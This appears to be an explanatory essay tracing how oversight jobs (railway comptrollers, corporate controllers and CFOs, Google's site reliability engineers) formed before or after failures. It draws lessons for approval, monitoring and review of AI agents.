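# How oversight jobs formed around earlier technologies, and what they suggest about supervising AI agents

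## What an oversight job is, and how to tell whether it came before a failure

An oversight job is a post whose main duty is to check, limit or stop work that other people or machines do. Financial controllers, site reliability engineers and clinical safety officers all hold such jobs. These jobs sometimes appear when a technology or an organisation outgrows the people who used to supervise it. One question about their history is whether employers and governments appoint someone to watch a technology before it fails badly or only afterwards.

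The question matters now because companies are handing work to AI agents and have to decide who, if anyone, will watch them. Earlier technologies can help with that decision, provided we date every case in the same way. This is hard to do, because two people can agree on every fact about a job and an accident and still disagree about which came first.

### Overseeing, running, designing and managing

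An inspector who has the authority to hold a train in the depot, and who is not responsible for the timetable, has an oversight job. The driver, the brake designer and the depot manager do not, though each helps keep the train safe. The driver watches the signals and brakes when one turns red, but the driver's job is to move the train. The engineer who designed the brakes limited what the train can do, then went on to the next design. The depot manager checks the drivers' work but is also responsible for punctuality, which gives the manager a reason to let out a train that may be unsafe.

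Real jobs mix checking with other work, so the definition has to depend on the main duty. A rough test is what would be left of the job without the checking. A train driver would still have a train to drive, while an inspector would have nothing to do.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The overseer takes in signals from the system at a set frequency and interprets them, judges how dangerous the situation is, decides what to do (by fixed rules or by judgement, with a note of the reasons), and then steps in or leaves things alone. These activities alone don't distinguish an oversight job, because a good train driver does most of them every few minutes. An inspector differs from the driver in applying them to somebody else's work.

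### AI agents and the three forms of supervision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, with little human input. An agent asked to return a pair of shoes might find the order in the customer's email, open the shop's website, fill in the returns form and book a courier. A chatbot that only explained the returns policy would not be an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) used a similar definition for software in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. An agent had to plan and act on its own, using tools, so a program that only completes code as the programmer types did not count.

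A person can supervise the shoe return at three moments. Approval is consent before an action, as when the agent stops and asks before it submits the form. Monitoring is watching during the action while able to step in. Review is checking afterwards, perhaps by reading a list of everything the agent did that day. Other writers divide supervision differently. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), for instance, treats the request for confirmation as part of real-time oversight.

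Approval gives a person the most control over an agent, but only if the agent asks before doing something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterwards notification rather than control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring approval at chosen points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing the requirement for agents that have proved reliable. Under the scheme in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval have to wait, so the agent could go on comparing prices for a new pair of shoes while a person reviewed the refund form.

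*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's results is not enough, because people do not reliably catch AI systems' errors from outputs alone. Testing beforehand is not enough either. Agents are meant to work without anyone spelling out their steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. The remaining option is to supervise the agent while it is running. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) agrees that meaningful oversight includes watching in real time and being able to override the agent, but explains that this may not work. Agents can act faster than any person can follow, several may interact at once, and close watching costs money and reduces the autonomy that made the agent worth having.

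Much therefore depends on the span of supervision, the number of machines or agents one person oversees at a time. Someone watching a single agent return shoes can read each page as it loads, but someone watching forty agents has to choose which moments to look at. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests that people contribute most at decision points and when something looks abnormal, but leaves open where the threshold for involving them should be, especially when one operator runs many agents.

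Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use software agents and found four forms of oversight. Only two of them, real-time monitoring and review after the fact, match the terms above. The other two come earlier. Developers configured what an agent could do before giving it any task, and they worked out a plan with it. Both resemble approval, but consent to a plan or to a class of actions is looser than consent to one action. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced users, so the interviews can show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

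These people were developers who watched agents as part of building software. By the definition above, they did oversight but did not have oversight jobs.

### From a task on the side to an occupation

Sociologists' standard account of how a task becomes an occupation applies equally well to oversight. At first, somebody does the task alongside other work. Then an employer creates a full-time post with a title. Schools begin to train people for it, and practitioners form an association. Finally, a public authority licenses the practitioners or requires organisations to employ one.

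The best-known study of this sequence is *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), in which the sociologist Harold Wilensky traced the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical process by which the established professions had gained that status. He classed accountancy in the United States as an established profession. According to *プロフェッション理論の展開* (Hirano 2010), a Japanese survey of theories of the professions, Wilensky dated its becoming one to 1917, when American accountants adopted a code of ethics.

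The earlier steps, which Hirano takes from later work by Keith Macdonald, came in the expected order. The University of Pennsylvania set up the first accounting course in 1883, accountants formed a national association in 1887, and New York State held its first certifying examination on December 1, 1896, according to HistoryNet. The ethics code came 34 years after the first course. Choosing a different endpoint can give a much longer time. *The History of Professionalization in U.S. Public Accountancy* (2011) counts about 130 years of effort, starting in 1850, before the American public regarded accountants as an elite profession.

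The order was different in Scotland. Accountants there got most of their income from bankruptcies, and in 1851 they collected 78 per cent of the fees paid to trustees of bankrupt estates. In 1853 a bill to reform the bankruptcy law threatened to remove a role that accountants often filled. The accountants of Edinburgh founded a society, showed that accountants had handled five-sixths of the property in Scottish bankruptcies, and got the result they wanted. They received a royal charter in 1854, and only those who joined later had to take examinations. By a count that Hirano reproduces, their petition for the charter mentioned links with the courts thirteen times and skill in accounting twice.

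American librarians also organised before they had formal training. *Librarians as Professionals* (Asheim, 1978) dates their national association to 1876 and the first formal library school to 1887. Social workers had a national association in 1874, four years before lawyers did. An early association evidently did little for an occupation's standing, since textbooks long ranked both librarians and social workers as only "semi-professions".

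In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the 1964 article, Wilensky (1980) attributed such deviations to power struggles of the kind all occupations go through. The Edinburgh case fits that explanation well. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott (1998) went further and rejected the idea of a sequence that carries occupations upward, telling librarians, "There is no escalator." Occupations create examinations, licences and codes, but none of these protects them when new knowledge changes the work or a rival occupation takes part of it away. Abbott argued for studying the work and who or what does it. Expertise can belong to a person, but it can also be built into an organisation's routines or an object such as a printed legal form or a calculating machine.

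Abbott's objection seems right for oversight jobs. The lack of a job does not prove that nothing is being checked, because software or a department's procedures may do the checking. The stages also need not happen in order. A law can require a post that no one has ever held, in which case the last stage happens at the same time as the second or before it. The stages are still useful as a list of events that may happen, each of which can be dated separately.

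### The dating rule

Two of those stages, the first titled post and the legal requirement, matter for deciding whether a job came before or after a failure. Associations can form for reasons that have little to do with danger, as Edinburgh's did. A licence for practitioners is also different from a requirement that employers hire them. New York's examination determined who could become a certified public accountant, but it did not require companies to hire one.

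For each job, then, there are five things to record.

- Wide use: the year by which ordinary organisations, and not just the makers and a few early triallists, ran the technology as routine.
- First post: the earliest known appointment of a person to the job under a recognisable title.
- Mandate: the first law, licence condition or binding standard that requires an organisation to fill the job.
- First major failure: the first event that kills people, causes very large losses or prompts a public inquiry, and that people blame on the technology or on how its owners ran it.
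- Trigger: the event or finding that those who created the job gave as their reason.

The lag is the year of the first post minus the year of the first major failure. A second lag uses the year of the mandate instead of the year of the first post. A negative lag means the job or mandate came before the failure. If the technology has had no major failure, neither lag can be calculated, so the entry is blank.

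One job can easily have a negative lag for its first post and a positive lag for its mandate. A single cautious employer can create a first post, but a legislature or regulator has to impose a mandate over the objections of everyone who would have to pay. The two dates also mark different amounts of protection, since a first post may cover only one site out of hundreds.

The list includes wide use because a negative lag means little without it. A post created when only three laboratories had the machine differs from one created after twenty years of routine use that happened to pass without a failure. The trigger has its own entry because order in time is weak evidence of cause. A job may appear a year after a disaster but result from a budget decision made before it. Stated reasons can also mislead, since people who create a post may give the reason that sounds best.

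Failures of an older technology go in a separate entry. New machines usually replace an older technology that has often already killed people. If those deaths counted as failures of the new machine, almost every oversight job would appear to have come after a failure.

A list of oversight jobs leaves out the technologies that failed and never got an overseer. Even with careful dating, it can show how long the lag was where a job appeared, but not how likely a job is to appear.

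### An invented example

Suppose that ports once used hand-driven cranes and then went over to automatic ones. Everything in the table is made up.

| Entry | What happened | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the older technology | A hand-driven crane collapses and kills nine dockers | 1985 |
| Wide use | Most large ports run automatic cranes | 1990 |
| First post | One port appoints a full-time crane warden, who may halt any automatic crane | 1992 |
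| Trigger for the post | The port cites the collapse of 1985 | – |
| First major failure | An automatic crane drops a container and kills four people | 1998 |
| Mandate | A law requires every port to employ a warden | 2001 |
| Trigger for the mandate | Ministers cite the deaths of 1998 | – |

The warden's post dates from 1992, six years before the 1998 failure, so its lag is minus six years. The legal mandate followed in 2001, so its lag is plus three. A historian could therefore attribute the job to the failure or to foresight, depending on whether they read only the statute book or only the port's staff records.

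The two kinds of crane need separate entries. Counting them together would move the first major failure back to 1985 and change the lag for the post to plus seven years, which would wrongly suggest that nobody watched automatic cranes until cranes had killed people. Leaving out the 1985 collapse would also mislead, because the port did learn from deaths, though not from deaths caused by the new machines. The trigger is therefore recorded separately too.

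The result is also more sensitive to a missed failure than to a missed job. If another port turned out to have had a warden in 1989, the lag would go from minus six to minus nine, and the job would still have come first. But evidence that an automatic crane killed two people abroad in 1991 would change the lag to plus one, putting the failure before the job. For any job that seems to have come first, the search for an earlier failure therefore deserves the most effort.

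## The financial controller: oversight created by delegation and liability

A financial controller (spelled "comptroller" in older documents) keeps a company's accounts and checks what other people do with its money. In the United States the job took shape on the railways, which grew too large for their owners to watch before most other companies did.

Controllers fit the definition of an oversight job less neatly than train inspectors do, because they also produce some of the figures they check and would still have a ledger to keep if they did no checking. The railway comptrollers spent enough of their time checking other people to qualify. The chief financial officers who later rose above them are harder to classify.

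### Money that the owners could not see

Early American railways were rarely more than one or two hundred miles long. The officer who ran one knew all of its track and nearly all of its employees, and he travelled the line constantly. The railway writer Logan McPherson, quoted in Peabody's *Railway Organization and Management* (1924), wrote that as lines lengthened and merged, the officer had to delegate some of his authority but could still inspect the work in person. Later the largest systems ran for thousands of miles, and McPherson described their results as "absolutely beyond unaided physical perception".

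Cash made the problem worse. The Erie Railroad, one of the long trunk lines of the 1850s, had 4,000 employees along 500 miles of track, according to the University of Groningen's *Managing Big Business*. Hundreds of station agents and conductors collected its money, and no single office handled all of it. If a conductor pocketed a fare, head office had no easy way to learn that the passenger had been on the train.

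The owners were even further away. Peabody cites a 1910 speech in which the speaker counted 440,000 railway stockholders and estimated that, with bondholders, about a million people and institutions held railway securities. Among them were children, charities and savings banks. Stockholders elected the directors but could not normally tell them how to run the business between elections. The directors chose a president, who depended on information from his departments.

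### What the comptroller received, checked and reported

Peabody, formerly the statistician of the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway, described the comptroller's duties in a 1916 textbook for students of the railway business. The post was mature by then, and comptrollers of the 1880s may well have done less.

The comptroller decided how every department kept its accounts, and he could demand information from any official or employee. His auditors told him what station agents and conductors had collected. The treasurer sent him a daily report of money received and paid out, which he verified. He then reported all receipts and payments to the board of directors.

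The treasurer held the company's cash and securities and paid its bills. The comptroller held none of the money but had the right to count it. He checked the treasurer's cash and bank deposits about once a quarter. He usually examined the securities once a year, though he could do so at any time. Payrolls, bills and claims needed his approval. His office held the general ledger and the receipts for bills the treasurer had paid.

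Peabody lists these duties without arguing for the division, but dividing them makes it harder for either officer to steal alone. A treasurer who also keeps the ledger can take $1,000 and never write it down. If somebody else keeps the ledger, the next count will be $1,000 short of what the ledger shows. The two officers can still steal together.

The same idea applied to station agents. If an agent reported $500 in freight charges, the auditors entered $500 against the agent's name. If the treasurer then reported receiving only $460, the agent owed $40. This caught agents who kept money they had reported, but it could miss one who left a shipment out of the reports. The company therefore employed travelling auditors, who visited stations at irregular intervals to examine the agents' accounts. Several large railways also had train auditors, who could board anywhere, count the passengers and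 compare the number with the conductor's tickets. They did this openly and gave the conductor a copy of their findings, because such checks had caused bad feeling in the past.

In the terms used for AI agents, most of this work was approval or review, and only the train auditors came close to monitoring. Machines did some of the labour. Clerks punched a card for each shipment, and a boy with a sorting machine could sort at least 10,000 cards an hour. With these machines, the Pennsylvania Railroad could estimate a day's freight earnings to within one per cent.

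### Growth as the stated reason

The Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad had a comptroller, W. J. Ladd, by 1883. The Newberry Library in Chicago holds his letters from that year, which concern the decisions of the board in Boston on matters such as salaries, dividends and contracts with other railways. The company also had a general auditor, J. L. Lathrop, who sent handwritten statements of earnings and expenses. Judging from one year's letters, which are limited evidence, Lathrop's work was closer to that of Peabody's comptroller than Ladd's was, so a search for the title alone could easily identify the wrong person.

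Auditors go back further, as the business historian Alfred Chandler (1965) notes in *The Railroads*. A plan of 1852 put the Pennsylvania Railroad's internal accounts under an "Auditor", who belonged to the department that ran the trains and reported to its general superintendent. He therefore answered to one of the people whose spending he recorded, which makes 1852 a doubtful date for the first oversight post. By Peabody's time the Pennsylvania had two comptrollers, in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, both reporting to a vice president.

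Peabody explains that in the early days, the freight agent's office kept the freight accounts, the passenger agent's office kept the passenger accounts, and the superintendent's office recorded the company's spending. Summaries went to the treasurer or another officer, who published the results. The departments kept their figures differently, so nobody could usefully compare them. The railways set up accounting departments because they wanted one authority over all the accounts, partly to protect their revenue and partly to make comparison possible. Peabody does not mention a theft or a collision among the reasons.

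Chandler also attributes the railways' new management methods to scale. The railways had to raise and control large amounts of capital, run equipment scattered over great distances and supervise thousands of specialised workers. The Baltimore and Ohio's board adopted a new management system in February 1847. The company had explained the need for it in its annual report for 1846, alongside its plans to build the line across the mountains.

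Growth therefore seems to have been the trigger, but the evidence is thin, and a retired railwayman writing decades later might well have left out an embarrassing fraud. The lag between the first large fraud on a railway's accounts and the first comptroller is unknown because both dates are uncertain. A comptroller existed by 1883, but he may not have been the first. The safest conclusion is that railways had people checking their money long before any law required companies in general to name a controller.

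### Why controllers accepted liability

On December 29, 1931, eight controllers met in New York to settle the last details of a new association, the Controllers Institute of America. The Institute, which closed its first financial year with $47.65 in the bank, later became Financial Executives International. According to that organization's history of those years, the founders hoped to define their profession, agree on practical standards and an ethical ideal, and work with the government to improve the economy.

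It had 30 members at the end of 1931 and 100 by April 1932. It reached 200 in November 1933, having grown by about five members a month. Growth then rose to about fourteen a month, and membership reached 666 in August 1936. The faster growth began soon after Congress gave controllers a legal role. But the economy was also recovering, and young associations often grow quickly, so we can't tell from these figures whether the legal role contributed.

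The controller's legal role came from the response to the stock market crash of 1929. In May 1933, the U.S. Congress passed the Securities Act, which required companies to file a registration statement with facts about their finances before selling securities to the public. According to *Bookkeeper-Controller-CFO* (Doron, Baker and Zucker, 2019), Arthur Tucker's testimony about the bill led Congress to include the controller, or chief accounting officer, among the people the Act specifically made liable for false statements.

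Section 6 of the Act listed who had to sign the registration statement: the company, its principal executive and financial officers, its "comptroller or principal accounting officer", and a majority of its directors. Section 11 let buyers of the securities sue everyone who had signed if the statement contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact.

If a company overstated its profits, people who bought its shares and lost money could sue the controller personally, unless they had known of the falsehood when they bought. To avoid liability, the controller had to prove that he had made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds to believe the figures and did believe them. The Act judged reasonableness by what the law expects of someone entrusted with other people's property. The company could not use this defence.

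A signer could also avoid liability by resigning or refusing to act before the statement took effect, and telling both the company and the federal regulator in writing that he would not be responsible for it. A controller whose president wanted a better profit figure could threaten to do this, which the president would very much dislike.

*The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) reproduces an exchange from the Senate hearings that suggests why controllers might have wanted to be on the list of people who could be sued. Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, appeared the day after the controllers' representative. Senator Barkley asked whether Carter's organisation had any connection with theirs. "We audit the controllers," Carter replied. When Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience." Carter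 also said that a controller "is not independent", because he worked for the company and took orders from his superiors.

Carter had an interest in the matter. The draft bill provided for government auditors, and he persuaded the committee to give the work to private accountants like his own members. But he told the senators the truth about controllers, and it threatened to reduce them to clerks whose figures someone else had to vouch for. The required signature improved their position by putting them on the same list as the president and the directors, and a controller could hold up a sale of shares by refusing to sign. The requirement also gave employers a reason to hire someone competent enough to take the risk. Unlike the accountants of Edinburgh, who had turned to the law to protect work they already did, the controllers took on a new risk in return for higher status.

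Controllers did not always enjoy this position. In 1935 the Institute's magazine ran an article on what to do when a controller's ethical standards differed from the company's. A 1937 headline carried the complaint that the law required controllers to guess at the best financial policies.

The Act was only a partial mandate. It required a signature from whoever was in charge of the accounts, so a company with a head bookkeeper could comply without creating a new post. It also did not require that person to be separate from the treasurer, although the railways had separated the two roles. If the crash of 1929 counts as the major failure, the lag for this partial mandate is plus four years. Controllers had been at work for decades by then, and speculation and easy credit contributed more to the crash than bad bookkeeping did.

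### A forger in Philadelphia

Six years after the Act, federal officials were treating controllers as important. In *Before the Auditor Comes*, a speech to the Institute's members in Cleveland, Healy (1939) placed the primary responsibility for proper accounting on company management "in the person of the controller". Healy sat on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934 to enforce the securities laws. He argued that investors had to rely on the controller's work and should think of the outside audit as a sort of insurance. A year later, in *Independence and Cooperation*, the SEC's chief accountant, Werntz (1940), told another meeting that the commission had asked controllers for advice on improving its requirements.

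Healy illustrated the need for internal checks with the Monroe Loan Company, which lent people up to $300 at a time. The manager of its large Philadelphia branch invented borrowers, approved their applications and took the loan money himself. He made the monthly repayments on time so that the head office in Newark would not become suspicious, but he had to forge more loans to cover them. In a little under a year, 2,000 of the branch's 2,800 outstanding loans were fake, and the company's books showed more than $400,000 of assets that did not exist.

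The outside auditor had certified the accounts without visiting any branch. The fraud was discovered because the company had to register with the SEC, whose staff suggested that someone visit the branches. In Philadelphia, investigators found the forgeries almost at once. All 2,000 applications were in the same handwriting, and none of the borrowers had ever paid late, which was unheard of in the small-loan business.

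The railways had dealt with this problem by using travelling auditors and by having different people hold the cash and keep the books. Monroe's manager approved the loans, paid them out and recorded the repayments. The staff in Newark saw only the paperwork, and a person who controls all the paperwork can make the records match each other.

### The rise of the finance chief

For several decades after the war, controllers and treasurers kept the books, prepared tax returns and helped with budgets, usually after others had settled the company's strategy. Then large companies began to appoint a chief financial officer (CFO) above them.

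In *Le triomphe du directeur financier* (2003), the sociologist Dirk Zorn measured how fast this happened. He and other researchers sampled large American companies in 22 industries from every *Fortune* ranking published between 1963 and 2000, so that the sample would include companies that had later failed or merged. After removing duplicates and privately held firms, they had 429 companies. For each year, Zorn used a standard business directory to check whether each company had a CFO among its senior officers.

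None of the companies had a chief financial officer (CFO) before the late 1960s. A decade later 8 per cent did, and by 2000 the share had passed 80 per cent. Most of the earliest appointments were at conglomerates. Olin, which made chemicals and aluminium, published books and sold mobile homes, named a CFO in 1970.

Zorn argues that a change in accounting rules set off the rapid growth. Inflation was high in the 1970s, and regulators worried that ordinary accounts made companies look more profitable than they were. A machine bought for $100,000 might cost $180,000 to replace. If it lasted ten years, a company would deduct $10,000 a year from its profits using the original price, but $18,000 using the replacement price. In 1976 the SEC ordered about 1,000 large companies to report replacement costs, and in 1979 the body that sets American accounting standards extended the requirement.

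Research on how much this would hurt companies was inconclusive, though one study of companies that had adopted the method found that pre-tax profits fell by an average of 19 per cent. The business press exaggerated the danger, in Zorn's view, and presented the CFO as the answer. Gary Wilson, then the CFO of the hotel company Marriott, compared the new accounts to Greek and argued that somebody had to translate them for top management, and that the CFO was the right person to do it.

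The counts are convincing, since Zorn checked a sample of the directory's entries against company filings and found that the top titles almost always matched. The explanation is less certain because it rests here largely on timing and on quotations from the business press, and inflation was also making it harder for companies to borrow. A directory of titles cannot show how many of the new CFOs were treasurers with a new title, although Zorn believes that the title marked a real shift of power. Doron and colleagues put more weight on the growing complexity of corporate finance and reporting. Zorn doubts that practical need is enough to explain the change, because the number of CFOs kept rising even as the reasons for having one changed.

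On either account, companies created these posts to cope with complicated finances or to protect their reported profits, not in reaction to a fraud. Neither purpose is the same as checking what colleagues do with the money.

From the mid-1980s the job moved further from checking. Investors paid more attention to whether a company met stock analysts' profit forecasts, companies increasingly tied executives' pay to the share price, and the CFO came to manage both the forecasts and the price. Zorn quotes a 2002 *New York Times* article reporting that companies had begun hiring lawyers, bankers and consultants as CFOs for their skill in making deals, and that many CFOs left the dull work of watching the numbers to others. Without the checking, a CFO of the 1990s would still have had plenty to do, so by that test the job was not an oversight job.

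### Enron, WorldCom and the 2002 law

In 1999 the magazine *CFO* gave an award to Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had sponsored these awards. Its founder had written about controllers' duties and rank for the Institute's magazine in 1935. Within a few years of Fastow's award, the police had arrested him and the finance chiefs of the telephone company WorldCom and the conglomerate Tyco, and Arthur Andersen had collapsed.

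WorldCom's finance staff, including the controller, inflated the company's reported profits by recording ordinary running costs as long-term investments. The company's internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002. Internal auditors are employees who examine other departments' records, much as the railways' travelling auditors did. WorldCom's were no more independent of the company than the controllers whom Carter had belittled in 1933. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had the independence that Carter recommended but did not find the fraud. In this case, having no part in preparing the accounts evidently mattered more than working for a different employer.

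Zorn thinks such frauds happened because finance chiefs had come to see the share price as their main responsibility, and false accounts were one way to support it. He does not think greed explains them. Going Concern's *Pressure from CEOs More Likely to Lead CFO Shenanigans Than Monetary Gain* summarises research which found that pressure from the chief executive draws finance chiefs into accounting fraud more often than the prospect of personal gain does. The two explanations are compatible, since a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price has good reason to apply that pressure.

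Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the CFO to each sign the company's financial statements twice. Under the Act, a CFO who knowingly signs materially false figures commits a crime. The 1933 Act had required the accounting officer to sign when a company sold securities. The new requirement covers regular reports and applies to the two top executives, so the chief executive can no longer leave the risk to a subordinate.

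Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, told a conference of finance executives in 2003 that they were, perhaps above all, the people who say no. Zorn expected that CFOs would become even more powerful if they really took on this role. But a CFO may have to say no to a chief executive who can fire him. Going Concern therefore suggests that boards, or their audit committees, take a larger part in hiring and evaluating finance chiefs.

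## The site reliability engineer: oversight designed inside a company

A site reliability engineer (SRE) keeps a large online service, such as a search engine, running and can stop colleagues from releasing new versions when the service has failed too often. Google created the job in 2003. A controller could hold up a sale of shares because an Act of Congress required the controller's signature. No law gave Google's SREs the power to block a release, so that power had to come from rules inside the company.

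### Why developers and operators fought

Software companies used to divide the work between developers, who wrote the software, and operators, who kept it running. Developers got credit for launching features that people used. Operators carried a pager that went off when the service broke, so they preferred weeks when nothing happened.

These aims conflict because most outages follow a change, whether a new feature or only a new setting. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's SRE team, puts the share at roughly 70 per cent in the *Introduction* to Google's book on the job. He later joked, in Google's *Production Problems Are For All! with Ben Treynor Sloss*, that to make Google really reliable he would shut down the system that stores its code and take a couple of months' holiday.

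Neither side could openly admit what it wanted without looking bad, so they fought indirectly. Operators set up launch reviews, some with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by replacing some launches with "incremental updates" or by splitting up the product so that fewer features needed a review.

The operators also lacked information. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers know how much time and effort went into a release, while the people who run the service know how reliable it has been. To judge a launch on its merits, an operator had to rely on the developers who wanted to launch.

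### Seven production engineers

Sloss, who appears as Ben Treynor in older documents, joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had spent his career in software engineering, and he set up the team the way he would have wanted it if he had worked in it. He hired people who would soon get bored doing tasks by hand and could write programs to do them instead.

To protect the time for writing those programs, a rule limited SREs to spending at most half their hours on operations, which included answering the pager and all manual tasks. Without a limit, doubling the size of a service would double the manual work and the number of people needed to do it. Managers measured how teams spent their time. If a team went over the limit, the extra work went back to the developers, who had to handle bug reports and take pager shifts. Sloss told Murphy in the interview *In Conversation*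 that Google sometimes dissolved a team that had slipped into doing mostly operations.

Developers and SREs also shared one headcount. Suppose a product has 50 posts. If it breaks so often that it needs ten SREs, 40 posts are left for developers, but if it needs only four SREs, 46 are left. A manager who wants more developers therefore has a reason to make the product easier to run.

SREs could also move to another team whenever they liked. Sloss warned developers that if they built something miserable to run, the SREs would leave, he would let them, and the developers would have to run it themselves. He described working out these rules over about fifteen years, so the seven engineers of 2003 probably did not have all of them.

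By the test used for train inspectors, this is only partly an oversight job, because an SRE would still have a pager to answer and software to write without the checking. But SREs do examine a new service before they agree to run it, watch it while it runs, and investigate its failures afterwards. They can also stop other people's releases, which makes the job comparable to a controller's.

### Growth or an outage?

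Google's own accounts differ on what prompted the job. Petoff, in *The Origins of SRE from the Director of SRE Education at Google*, attributes it to growth. Google was expanding so fast that running its services the traditional way would have cost too much, and its recruiters probably could not have found enough people. Sloss also mentions the cost of growth, but gives his own background as the original motive. Neither describes an outage that led to the job.

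Both wrote many years later, though, for readers they hoped would adopt the practice, so they had little reason to mention an early embarrassment. Growth is the better-supported explanation, as it was for the railway comptrollers, but the evidence has the same weakness in both cases.

In his foreword to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, Sloss recalls that Google then had two small data centres with a few thousand servers each. Its computing power has since grown more than a thousandfold.

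The date of the first post, 2003, is fairly firm, but others did the work earlier. A biography for *Keys to SRE*, a talk by Ben Treynor Sloss (Treynor, 2014), gives his title on joining Google that year as "Site Reliability Tsar". However, The Irish Times' *Google chief's endless search for fast and reliable services* reports that a small team of senior engineers already looked after the search engine when he arrived. In the summer of 2006, Sloss saw Google's traffic falling all over the world during the World Cup final and asked an engineer what was wrong. The engineer found an email from four years before in which Sloss's predecessor had asked the same thing.

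These accounts name no major failure at Google before 2003, so its lag has to stay blank. Other companies also ran large websites, and one of them may well have had a ruinous outage before then. A single such case would mean that the failure came before the job.

### The error budget

SREs accept some failures. Sloss argues that 100 per cent reliability is the wrong target for almost any service, with pacemakers an exception, because people reach the service through laptops, home networks and internet providers that fail far more often. Each improvement also costs more than the last, sometimes a hundred times more. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would bring in about $900, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

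The managers of a product therefore choose a target below 100 per cent. What remains is the error budget:

error budget = 1 − reliability target

A target of 99.9 per cent leaves a budget of 0.1 per cent. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, the service can be down for 43.2 minutes. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is nearly always working for some of its users. A service that received a million requests in the period could fail to answer 1,000 of them and stay within its budget.

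Developers can release what they like until the error budget runs out, and then launches stop. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy, exempts only fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs, and it keeps the freeze in place until the service is back within its target.

Suppose a service has steady traffic and a target of 99.9 per cent, measured over the previous 30 days. Normally 0.05 per cent of its requests fail, a rate Google Cloud uses in its own hypothetical cases. These errors use half the budget, the equivalent of 21.6 minutes of complete downtime. Then the developers put out a release that makes half of all requests fail, and the engineers take 50 minutes to undo it, which counts as another 25 minutes of complete downtime. The total is now 46.6 minutes, 3.4 more than the budget allows, so launches stop.

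If nothing else changes, the freeze lasts 30 days, until that Tuesday drops out of the count. But if the developers halve the everyday errors, the total falls by 0.36 minutes a day, and launches can resume after about ten days. The freeze therefore gives them a good reason to fix small faults they might otherwise leave for years.

Thurgood's policy also requires a written investigation of any incident that uses more than 20 per cent of a four-week budget. Walcer and colleagues describe how a change to YouTube's settings disabled the site for 13 minutes. If the target were 99.9 per cent, that outage would use 30 per cent of a 30-day budget, so it would probably have required an investigation under the policy. Trying the change on a small part of the system first could have caught the problem before it affected everyone.

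### Burn rates and when to wake someone

A service that will use up its thirty-day budget by lunchtime is cause for alarm, but one that will use it up on the thirtieth day is not. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast a service is using its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the whole period. At a rate of 2, it lasts half as long.

burn rate = current error rate ÷ error budget

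share of budget used = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ length of the period

Thirty days is 720 hours, so at a burn rate of 14.4, one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2 per cent, of the budget. For a service with a 99.9 per cent target, that burn rate means 1.44 per cent of requests are failing.

| Burn rate | Requests failing, with a 99.9 per cent target | Time until the budget is gone | Suggested response |
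|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 30 days | A task for working hours, if it lasts three days |
| 6 | 0.6 per cent | 5 days | Page an engineer, if it lasts six hours |
| 14.4 | 1.44 per cent | 50 hours | Page an engineer, if it lasts an hour |
| 1,000 | 100 per cent | 43 minutes | Page an engineer |

The software compares these rates with averages over the whole three days, six hours or one hour, so a severe failure sets off the alarm much sooner than a mild one. On the bad Tuesday, with half of all requests failing, the one-hour average would have passed 1.44 per cent in less than two minutes. Engineers would have spent most of the 50 minutes finding and undoing the fault.

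A simpler alarm could go off whenever more than 0.1 per cent of requests failed over ten minutes. Google calculates that this alarm could page someone 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Engineers would soon stop paying attention. Google wants an on-call site reliability engineer to handle no more than two events in a shift of eight to twelve hours, which leaves time to repair the service and work out what happened. It thus limits the span of supervision by the number of events that require a person's attention, regardless of how many machines there are.

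With stricter targets, people can't respond to a complete outage in time. At a target of 99.999 per cent, the outage uses up a month's error budget in 26 seconds, and Sloss reckons that people typically take at least two minutes to respond. The company therefore has to limit the damage in advance, through the way it releases software. If a faulty release goes to only 1 per cent of users at first, the same budget lasts 43 minutes.

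### What gives the number its authority

An error budget lets an SRE stop a launch by showing that the service has missed its reliability target. Without one, the SRE would have to show that the launch was dangerous, and the developers would know more about it. The developers and managers accepted the target earlier, when no particular launch was at stake. Sloss told Murphy that SREs "measure and enforce" but do not judge. Launches therefore stop when the target is missed, even though a developer may well be right that a particular feature is safe.

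The rule also restricts the SREs, who cannot block a release they dislike while there is budget left. It made developers watch each other too, which Sloss had not expected. Several teams often work on one service, and a team with a big launch next week does not want another team's badly tested feature to use up the budget first. Developers can find out far more easily than an SRE how much testing their colleagues have done.

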